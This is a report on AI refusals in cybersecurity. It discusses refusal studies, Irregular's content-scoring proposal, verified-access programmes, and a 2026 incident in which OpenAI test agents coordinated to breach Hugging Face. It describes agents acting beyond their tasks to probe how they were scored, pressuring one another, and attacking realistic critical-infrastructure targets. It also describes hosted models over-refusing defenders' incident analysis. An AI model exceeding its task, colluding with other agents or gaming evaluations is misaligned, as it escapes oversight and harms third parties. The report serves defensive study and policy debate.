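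On the simpler tasks, refusals hardly mattered. Both versions of Gemma gave a usable answer about 97% of the time, and they were almost equally good at telling whether code was vulnerable (58.4% correct for the ordinary version and 57.2% for the edited one). The wording still affected how well they named the type of flaw. Ordinary Gemma was right 23.0% of the time in a neutral review and 17.3% in an authorized one, while the edited version went from 18.0% to 18.8%. The edited versions of both models were slightly better than the ordinary ones at pointing to the vulnerable line, though all of them usually got it wrong.

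The gap was much larger for repairs. Li and colleagues asked both versions of Gemma to patch 59 flaws in Java programs under each wording, for 177 attempts per version.

| Result, of 177 attempts | Ordinary Gemma | Edited Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch in the answer | 53 | 120 |
| Patch could be applied to the code | 44 | 115 |
| Program compiled | 16 | 58 |
| Patch blocked the PoC | 3 | 12 |
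| Patch passed all tests | 2 | 6 |

Given the same code each time, ordinary Gemma produced a usable patch for 32 of the 59 flaws under neutral wording, 13 when the request mentioned authorization and 8 when it used security terms. This supports the finding from the student competition. If a programmer asked this model to repair the photo viewer's parser, calling the job an authorized security review could make a patch less likely. An unusable answer isn't always a refusal, though, because the model may have produced a patch that the researchers' software could not read.

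Gemma with weakened refusals did better than the ordinary version on requests that used the language of security work, but it was not better at repairs in general. Under neutral wording, the ordinary version produced slightly more patches that passed the final test: 2 against 1 in Java, 6 against 5 in Python, and 7 against 4 in C and C++. Editing a model's parameters can also change abilities unrelated to refusals, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of safety training.

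### Newer models and the 2024 rates

The competition rates are a record of how models behaved in 2024. Newer models seem to refuse ordinary security questions much less often. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, took 150 questions from a public security forum and sent them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered nearly all of the clearly benign questions in full. For 50 questions whose purpose or permission was unclear, the 400 responses divided as follows:

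| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 301 |
| Limited answer | 76 |
| Refusal by the model | 9 |
| Block by the provider's filter | 14 |

One model, MiniMax M2.5, produced eight of the nine refusals. The table also shows that the refusal rate depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The rate is about 2% if only the models' own refusals count, but 25% if blocks and limited answers are included, which is roughly how Campbell and colleagues treated weak answers.

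Forum questions differ from messages typed during an attack, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure a decline in refusals. The studies do suggest that some refusals have moved from the model to the provider's filter. A study that looked only at the answers of 2024 models would probably have missed these filter refusals. Saebo and colleagues have since tested how framing affects ten models from late 2026.

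### The argument about agents

Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more harm when an agent does the defending. A student whose request is refused can rephrase it, add background or do the job by hand. They argue that an agent can do none of these things and may fail silently, report that the job is complete and leave the system exposed. An agent responding to a break-in would also have to do the tasks that the models refused most. If the published rates applied and refusals were independent, an agent would complete one malware analysis and one hardening task without a refusal only 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562).

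They also worry about system prompts. Developers of security agents are likely to state in the prompt that the agent is authorized to analyse threats. If such statements raise suspicion, the model would be more likely to refuse any request the agent makes.

The study did not test any of this, since all of its data come from single messages by people. Some of the argument also fits current harnesses poorly. A parent agent in Claude Code can retry with more background, and ARTEMIS's researchers noticed no refusals when it ran on security prompts. Silent failure is a more realistic concern, because a parent can mistake a subagent's refusal for a technical problem. The competition could supply better evidence, because Anthropic entered a defending team of only Claude agents in the 2026 final, according to *nccdc nationals 2026*, an attacker's account by qweary.

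Tests of agents on offensive tasks suggest that refusal rates from chat are a poor guide to how agents behave. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models running inside Codex to attack websites. Some targets were harmless dummy pages that appeared under the addresses of real sites, and models refused between 3% and 100% of these tasks, depending on the model. Other targets were flaws placed in realistic pages of government, healthcare, power and transport sites. The researchers wanted the agents to refuse these tasks, but six of the eight models refused at most 5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every dummy task and none of the realistic ones. Overall, the less dangerous targets drew more refusals.

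Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models that don't refuse, while defenders have to follow their employers' rules. Defenders ran into refusals from hosted models during a real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But attackers sometimes use models with safeguards, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. Defenders can download open-weight models too, if their employers allow it. Llama 3.3, the only open-weight model of the three in the competition study, had the lowest refusal rate.

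## The Irregular proposal: judge the content of a request, not the stated intent

The GTG-1002 attackers falsely claimed to be authorized testers and got Claude's help, while the students studied by Campbell and colleagues seem to have gained nothing from a truthful claim. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed that AI providers ignore such claims and judge a request by what the model would do if it complied. They developed the proposal at Irregular, an AI security company, with some funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

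### Inconsistent answers

The paper's main example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to hold passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete the access logs. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of this request, which asked for the same actions but opened differently. All three refused the version that apparently announced a malicious purpose and complied with the other.

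Refusing a user who announces a crime is sensible, but it is worrying that a thief can get the same help by leaving out the announcement. The paper also reports that three leading models refused to help collect user posts from websites that block automated visitors, even though this seems less dangerous than stealing passwords. It doesn't name the models or report repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the inconsistency.

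Linder and colleagues also object to banning whole topics, which blocks valuable defensive work, and to relying on lists of attack techniques such as MITRE ATT&CK. They compare two requests for a guide to making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard catalogues of attacks put both requests in the same category, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more difficult and less common among legitimate users. Windows users often need programs to start automatically, and antivirus software would probably catch a malicious one.

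### The five properties

Raters score each request on five properties and ignore whatever the user says about their purpose.

| Property | What raters estimate | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work a full answer would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is malicious | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
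| Technical complexity | The security expertise a correct answer requires | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10); expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

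Linder and colleagues use four requests about the same code to show how a model's contribution to an attack can vary. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing, and looking for vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets and attacks them, it carries out nearly all of the attack.

An answer's offensive value depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm would follow. Risk covers the harm, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the chance of success rises, since a beginner gains more from an answer that would otherwise take ten years' experience to produce.

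Defensive value depends mainly on benefit and frequency. Complexity also matters, because an expert answer can help a defender who has no expert to ask. A high complexity score is therefore a reason to comply as well as a reason to refuse.

### From scores to a rule

An organization has to decide how much risk to accept before it can use the scores to answer a request. Linder and colleagues give three example policies but recommend none of them. Each policy is a short series of questions about the scores. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five properties.

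The paper acknowledges that the strictest policy would block many legitimate requests, such as a review of a company's domain name settings. Experts rated this review as contributing almost nothing to an attack and having significant defensive benefit, but the policy refuses it because they also rated its risk as medium. The most permissive policy allows a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about certain addresses, which could hide stolen data leaving the network.

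Taken literally, the strictest policy would also block requests to convert photos from one format to another, since the paper lists this as a task with negligible defensive benefit. A provider would first have to sort requests by topic, separating those about security from everything else.

### Three requests under two policies

Suppose users ask a model for three things: an explanation of the photo viewer's publicly disclosed flaw, a file to test whether the patch stops the crash, and a reliable exploit for the version people have installed. The scores below are illustrative.

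The cautious policy is the paper's strictest one. The permissive policy is invented, but it matches the paper's most permissive policy on all nine score combinations in the paper's list of example outcomes. The invented policy allows any low-risk request, and a medium-risk request if the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It allows a high-risk request only if the contribution is minimal, or if the task is common among legitimate users and doesn't require an expert. It refuses any critical-risk request.

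| | Explain the flaw | Write the crash test | Build the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | High |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Occasional | Quite uncommon |
| **Cautious policy** | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
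| **Permissive policy** | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

An attacker would learn where to look from the explanation but would still have to do most of the work. Its defensive benefit is only moderate because it concerns a single flaw. Both policies allow it, but an error in the paper's list of outcomes could affect this result. The list shows the strictest policy refusing a request with low risk and moderate benefit, which contradicts that policy's own rule.

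The crash test is harder to score because its contribution depends on the attack. The file provides nearly everything needed to crash someone's viewer, but very little of what is needed to take over their computer. Linder and colleagues advise raters to consider several plausible attacks, each with its own contribution and risk, but each request gets only one score for each property. A rater who combined the high contribution to the crash with the high risk of the takeover would describe an attack that doesn't exist. The scores in the table are for the file as a step towards a takeover. If a rater lowered the risk from medium to low, the cautious policy would allow the test, so one rating can determine whether a defender gets help checking a repair.

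Both policies refuse the exploit request. The model would do the main technical work, and few legitimate users would ask for it. If nearly everyone had installed the patch, a rater might lower the risk to medium, and the permissive policy would allow the exploit. Irregular's earlier post *Navigating Dual-Use* similarly suggests that a provider might refuse exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most systems should already have patched.

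### How well the paper supports the framework

Linder and colleagues developed the properties by having security experts write benign, dual-use and malicious requests and score them. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had the same scores but seemed to deserve different answers, and changed the properties to separate them. They stopped when they found no more obvious counterexamples.

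This is a reasonable way to design a framework but a weak test of it, because the same examples shaped the properties. The paper doesn't report the number of requests or experts, and it doesn't test a policy on a model. Its abstract claims that judging content resolves the inconsistencies in current models, but two versions of a request get the same scores only because the raters had instructions to ignore the difference between them. Consistency also doesn't show that a policy is good, since refusing every request would be just as consistent.

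The levels also seem unsettled. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, describes three levels for each property, while the paper defines four or five. Some examples in the paper's appendix use labels that appear in neither set, such as "useful in the periphery".

The paper reports only minor disagreement about offensive contribution, but calls the frequency scores highly subjective because experts rely on their own experience. It recommends using data on real requests instead. Raters also disagreed about whether one data extraction task required an apprentice or a practitioner. The paper gives no figures for how often such disagreements occurred.

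Saebo and colleagues measured how often experts agree on a similar judgement. Three security experts scored PoC requests on the four-level Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how little work a correct answer would leave for an attacker. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If two raters agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request crossed the threshold for each of Irregular's five properties, independently, they would agree on all five only 38% of the time (0.824⁵). With two properties, they would agree on both 68% of the time. They would agree on the final decision more often, since many disagreements wouldn't change it.

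Better instructions might not help much. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) studied 196 professional users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of flaws. The users rated common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. The inconsistency had more to do with the system's categories than with the users' experience. Still, 80% of the users found the system useful, so ratings can be useful without being perfectly consistent.

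Software would have to do the scoring, and its scores may still depend on the user's apparent purpose. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62% after researchers changed its internal representation of the user's intent from hostile to benign.

### The authorized tester and the thief

If an authorized exploit developer and a thief ask for the same exploit, a model that judges requests only by their content must either help both or refuse both.

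The main advantage of this approach is that users gain nothing by lying about their role. This matters because stated roles can make a model's decisions worse. When Saebo and colleagues added ordinary roles to requests, such as student or security engineer, Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer legitimate requests and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones.

A policy that treats everyone alike still depends on who usually asks. Linder and colleagues count defensive value across all users but offensive value for a single answer, on the grounds that a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. But the number of attackers who make a particular request also matters. Suppose 1,000 defenders would each gain $50 from an answer, and each attacker who received it would cause $10,000 of damage. With two attackers, the benefit is $50,000 and the harm is $20,000, so the provider should comply. With twenty,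 the harm is $200,000, so the provider should refuse. The five scores could be the same in both cases. The paper suggests adding the frequency of malicious requests as another property, though providers would have trouble measuring it.

Ignoring stated intent also discards useful evidence when someone admits to a harmful purpose. The permissive policy would allow a medium-risk request with moderate defensive benefit even if the user had said they were planning a burglary. A provider could fix this by refusing anyone who declares a malicious purpose and otherwise judging the content. Attackers would soon learn to hide their purpose, but the extra rule would inconvenience honest users very little.

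### Adding context and identity

In an earlier post, Irregular suggests using more information about the user, including how long they have used the system and how their requests have developed. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploits may deserve more scrutiny than someone with a long record of defensive research. This evidence has limits, because a new defender has no record and an attacker can steal an account that has one.

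The post also recommends some form of verification for dual-use requests above a certain technical complexity. It describes several options between allowing and refusing a request, such as allowing it while monitoring the user or only after an identity check.

These ideas are compatible with content scores. Linder and colleagues propose that future work define different policies for different levels of verification. For the photo viewer, anonymous users might get the cautious policy and verified users the permissive one, while approved penetration testers might also get help with the exploit. The scores would still matter for approved testers, because permission to test a photo viewer doesn't justify helping someone interfere with a hospital's backup power.

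Jones and colleagues argue for another kind of context, the system that the agent is about to attack. They agree that an agent can't reliably verify authorization, and they point out that users can forge the documents some models ask to see. But an agent can inspect a target before deciding, for example by reading its pages and checking its security certificate. Jones and colleagues divide targets into three groups:

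- Red targets, where the agent should always refuse: government, healthcare, power grids and transport.
- Green targets, where it should always help: obvious practice systems.
- Yellow targets, where the answer depends on context: everything else.

This would help distinguish an exploit test on a practice machine from an attack on a hospital. But it would also block a tester the hospital had hired, and it gives little guidance on yellow targets, which make up most security work. Inspection can also mislead an agent, because a real system may look like a practice machine.

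Even when inspection works, the model has to act on what it finds. In Jones and colleagues' tests on realistic pages from red targets, agents recognized the setting and refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Most of the models usually recognized that the sites were real but continued.

### What a subagent could score

Suppose a parent agent divides the work on the photo viewer exploit among four subagents. One finds the missing length check, another makes a file that crashes the viewer, a third studies how the viewer uses memory, and the last combines their results.

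Each subagent could estimate the technical complexity of its own task, since that depends mostly on the answer it has to produce. It would have much more trouble estimating its contribution, which Linder and colleagues define by how much of the whole attack remains to be done. The subagent that reads the code doesn't know what the others are doing. If it assumes the most likely purpose, it will score its contribution as minimal and help, but if it assumes the worst plausible purpose, it may refuse ordinary code reviews.

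The other scores also depend on missing facts. The risk depends partly on the target, which the parent may not have named. A crash file is more useful for defense if there is a patch to test, so a subagent working for an honest tester may score the benefit too low if its prompt doesn't mention the patch. Frequency is hard to score because a parent agent may write prompts that few people would write, so unusual wording may be weak evidence of a bad purpose.

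The subagent that combines the results can see more of the attack, so its request is the best place to catch it. But an attacker could combine the results without the model. The framework can also give the same scores to a request for guidance or code and a request for the model to carry out the actions itself. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, which matters for a subagent with permission to run commands on a live system.

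The Irregular proposal treats scoring individual requests as necessary but not sufficient, and cites GTG-1002 as a case where harmless-looking requests added up to an attack. A provider or harness that linked the requests could score the parent agent's whole task as well as each piece, and rescore the whole task as subagents return results.

A system doesn't necessarily refuse more requests when it can see earlier work. Saebo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra 50 tasks in Codex, each with an analysis, a proof of concept (PoC) and an exploit. They ran the tasks once with a fresh context window for every step and once with the agent's earlier work carried forward. Out of 100 requests for a PoC or exploit, the system refused 44 with fresh context and 41 with carried context. With carried context, the model's own refusals rose from 1 to 6, while the number of requests stopped by the provider's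 filter fell from 43 to 35. The experiment was a single run with one model. Each exploit request stated its goal openly in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a subagent sees only a harmless-looking piece.

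## Hugging Face, July 2026: hosted models refuse the defenders

Someone using a model to investigate a break-in has to show it the attacker's commands, so even an honest request contains a real attack. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. The hosted models its security team tried first refused much of the analysis, and the team moved the work to an open-weight model on its own machines.

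### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit flaws in software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure what its models could do, it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

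Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to hold material from ExploitGym and a related test.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed after investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. Most agents already had the right flag but had inferred that the scorer would also check how they got it.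 OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Parallel runs that began to cooperate

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep most of them separate. But they all installed software through one internal service, and some agents noticed traces of others there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

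Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These agents were separate runs of the test, and a hierarchy developed among them later. They were not subagents in the sense of Claude Code or ARTEMIS, because no parent agent had started them to do part of its own job. METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received an assignment that originated with this agent. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

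OpenAI believes the cooperation grew out of training in which some agents work together and delegate. The message board had no labels like those in Claude Code, where the harness marks a subagent's message as lacking the user's authority. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorized. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could push one another into unintended behaviour.

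METR also reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Similarly, most models in Jones and colleagues' tests recognized that websites were real and carried on. METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

### What the hosted models refused

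Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes the team's analysis of a log of more than 17,000 events. The team wanted agents to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, sending them large amounts of attack commands, exploit payloads (the code an exploit delivers) and traces of the channels used to control the compromised machines. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident response, two kinds of task that the models in the student competition also refused more often than average.

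Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Its later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). "A large part" implies that the models did some of the work, but none of these accounts gives a refusal rate.

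The July disclosure and the timeline also don't establish which layer refused the requests. The disclosure says guardrails "blocked" them, which suggests a provider filter. The timeline says "refused", which could describe either a filter or the model's own answer. An error message like the one Helton published would show which it was. The difference matters in an emergency because only a filter could be relaxed in time to help.

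### What the open-weight model did

Hugging Face replaced the hosted models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to noze, the team used it to decode the attackers' payloads and build an interface for examining the records. The extract on Schneier on Security confirms that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the encrypted payloads.

Decoding the logs showed the team which secrets the attackers had taken. A simple search without decoding found only a quarter as many. A team that relied on that search would have missed the rest, and any of those that still worked could have let the attackers back in. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, so it did not depend entirely on the list of stolen secrets.

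Running the model in-house also meant that neither the attack data nor the Hugging Face credentials referred to in the logs had to leave the company's systems.

Few organizations could have done the same at short notice. The team used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA (2026) had released on 25 June, two weeks before the attack. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time. Storing all of them at four bits each takes at least 375 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers would be enough, but a team would still need to have those machines and know how to set them up.

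The disclosure doesn't give an error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis. A model that doesn't refuse can still be wrong, as Claude was when it invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### How long the switch took

Hugging Face gave no figure for the delay. It said AI did in hours what would usually take days, but this compares AI with the usual methods, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that answered the same requests.

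The attackers' last recorded action was on the afternoon of 13 July, and the 16 July disclosure already described an analysis of the full log. The failed attempt, the switch and the first full analysis therefore probably took no more than about three days in total. The refusals alone presumably caused a much shorter delay.

There is also little reason to think the refusals prolonged the attack. Hugging Face says they happened during log analysis, and it recovered some of the most useful logs only while it was stopping the intrusion. noze reports a different problem, in detection, where several security systems had raised signals but nothing connected them into a clear picture while the attack was under way.

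Later accounts described a larger role for GLM-5.2 or greater harm from the refusals. Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 July that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack as well as to understand its scope. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credited it with containing GPT-5.6 Sol. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, wrote that switching models delayed the response.

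| Account | Claim | What Hugging Face reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | GLM-5.2 detected the attack | A monitoring system that used language models flagged it; the disclosure names GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis |
| Udinmwen | GLM-5.2 contained the attacker | Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
| Bianco | The switch delayed the response | The first models did not work, but the disclosure mentions no length of delay |

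Bianco's claim is the most plausible of the three, since trying one model and then setting up another must take some time. But the case is evidence that a well-equipped team got around an obstacle, not that a refusal caused damage.

### The "safety penalty"

Bianco calls the disadvantage that such refusals create for defenders a safety penalty. Most security teams can't build or run a frontier model, so they rent one with guardrails designed for the general public. When the model refuses to decode malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the job by hand. During an attack, the team can't make up the lost time.

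Bianco argues, as Campbell and colleagues did, that attackers avoid this problem by choosing models that don't refuse. He adds that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups switched to running models on their own machines.

He thinks the friction of using hosted models used to be worth accepting because they were far more capable than open-weight ones. In his view, open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while new hosted models such as Fable have tighter guardrails. He therefore wants defenders to have what he calls operational sovereignty, the final say over what their AI may do. He wants them to measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a second model ready or use one that does not refuse.

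Bianco bases his case on Hugging Face's experience and Campbell and colleagues' competition study, not on refusals in Talos's own agent work. Both sources support the claim that defenders encounter refusals, but neither measures how much longer an incident lasts as a result.

Even a low refusal rate could still cause problems for an agent that analyses thousands of events. Hugging Face grouped the attackers' actions into about 6,280 clusters. Suppose a model analysed each cluster separately, and an analyst needed ten minutes for each one it refused. A refusal rate of 1% would leave the analyst with 63 clusters and about ten hours of work. At 18.9%, the competition's rate for incident response, that would rise to about 1,190 clusters and nearly 200 hours. The refused clusters would probably be the ones with working payloads, which the team most needs to understand.

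The claim that safeguards place no burden on attackers is too strong. GTG-1002 and the Iranian operation both put up with Claude's safeguards to use a hosted model, which suggests they still found it better or more convenient than the alternatives.

The Hugging Face attack is also an unusual example of the imbalance. It came from a provider's own test with reduced safeguards, so looser rules for open-weight models did not contribute to it, and tighter filters on public products would not have prevented it. In its disclosure, Hugging Face had assumed that the attacker either got round a hosted model's restrictions or used an unrestricted open-weight model.

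How much defenders lose by switching to open-weight models depends on how good those models are. Saebo and colleagues have since compared them with hosted models on real vulnerabilities.

### Evidence and stolen material look the same

Hugging Face wrote that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

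Suppose a user uploads a log and asks a model to decode a payload and list every password in the file. An incident responder needs that list to know which passwords to replace, but a thief who has copied the log can use it to break in. GTG-1002 had Claude do similar work with stolen credentials. Either user could call the log evidence, and the provider can't see how they got it.

This argument doesn't justify refusing all forensic work, because the tasks differ even when the file is the same. Linder and colleagues would have a provider judge how much an answer adds to an attack:

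- A timeline of what happened adds very little.
- An explanation of a payload can add more, especially while other systems still have the flaw it uses.
- A list of working passwords could be enough for a new break-in.

A provider could allow the first, consider the second more carefully and restrict the third. That would have given Hugging Face part of what it needed without verifying its identity. But it requires checking what the user wants done with the material. A filter triggered by attack code anywhere in the input would block all three tasks, and the published accounts don't show whether such a filter blocked Hugging Face.

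Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. The main changes OpenAI promised in August were stronger isolation for agents, tighter limits on their internet access, more control over who can reach model weights, and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. These measures should make another such attack less likely, but they don't help responders when a filter blocks their requests.

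Providers address this more directly through verified access, which blocks approved defenders less often. The disclosure doesn't mention whether Hugging Face had such approval. Defenders would need approval before an attack for it to help much during one, and the Hugging Face team would still have had to send its logs to another company.

### Choosing a fallback before an attack

Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. noze recommends naming that model in the incident response plan and testing it in advance. This seems sensible even for a team with verified access, because a hosted service can also fail, or become unreachable when an attack forces the team to cut its network connections.

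The team could test the hosted model and the fallback on the logs of an old incident it already understands, and count refusals and errors separately for each type of task. If the hosted model refuses only to decode payloads, the fallback may need to do just that part. The test would also reveal if the fallback misses half the stolen credentials, before the team has to rely on its list.

Such a plan also depends on open-weight models staying available. Udinmwen notes that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI when Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 became news. A ban would restrict defenders who obey it, while attackers could keep the copies they had already downloaded. But releasing a model that will decode any payload for Hugging Face also gives it to everyone else, and no provider can monitor how they use it.

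## Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Hugging Face's security team had no way to prove to a hosted model that it was investigating an attack. With verified access, the provider checks who the user is before the work starts. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran such programmes, divided into tiers because most defenders never need help breaking into systems.

### How OpenAI's programme developed

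OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In the early months, OpenAI could reroute a suspicious-looking Codex request to an older model, GPT-5.2, and users could seek approval to avoid this. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added tiers for people who could show they worked as defenders.

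By June, OpenAI had three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 for code review and patching. Approved users could also use it for work such as malware analysis, with fewer interruptions. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for penetration tests and exploit development.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the current two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, including incident response and patch testing. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including exploit development.

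The announcement says that Blue removes the provider filter, but OpenAI warns on a help page from November that approved customers may still run into filter blocks and refusals by the model.

### What OpenAI checks and forbids

OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, before they can begin the identity check. It turns down anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain why it failed.

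An organization fills in a form about itself and its security work, and the person who submits it shows a government ID. The organization must use the approved workspace only for internal security work. Red and Blue require separate approvals.

Lying in the form has more serious consequences than lying in a prompt. Under OpenAI's participant agreement, false information there is a material breach. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

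The agreement forbids "Cyber Abuse", which includes credential theft, data theft, lateral movement and attacks that overload a service. It exempts authorized security testing, so whether an action counts as abuse can depend on the system owner's permission. OpenAI verifies the customer but does not routinely verify the owner's permission for each test.

### The gap between 1.5% and 95%

OpenAI measured the effect of the tiers with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test tracks how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

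| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These rates measure willingness rather than skill, since a model can respond with an exploit that doesn't work. They are also weak evidence of how models handle ordinary security questions, most of which GPT-5.6 Sol answers. OpenAI does not publish the number of requests in the test, and the test does not show how well a model separates attackers from defenders.

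Removing the filter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so the model itself declines nearly all of these requests. When Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, the provider's filter accounted for most of the refusals. The tests used different models and tasks, but the results would be compatible even without those differences, because when a filter blocks a request first, the test can't show how the model would have answered.

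Approval for Blue can help a defender a great deal with malware analysis but hardly at all with an advanced exploit. OpenAI had to train a different model to change the result for advanced exploits.

In OpenAI's tests, the specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test that also graded the written report, probably because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, though its lead shrank when the limit was 600. A team that mainly needs clear reports for its programmers might therefore prefer Sol, even with access to both.

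### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricts its strongest general model, GPT-6 Astra, more than the smaller ones. It had delayed Astra's release in August because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By mid-November, OpenAI's rules for its current models were as follows:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
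|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, through the Blue setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Not available | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not available | Available after a further approval |

An approved Blue user must thus choose between the strongest model and the most permissive one. OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue users less often.

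GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities as "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them, which is some independent evidence that the model is useful to defenders. The same ability would help attackers, and OpenAI gave the model first to selected Red customers.

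### Anthropic's three tiers

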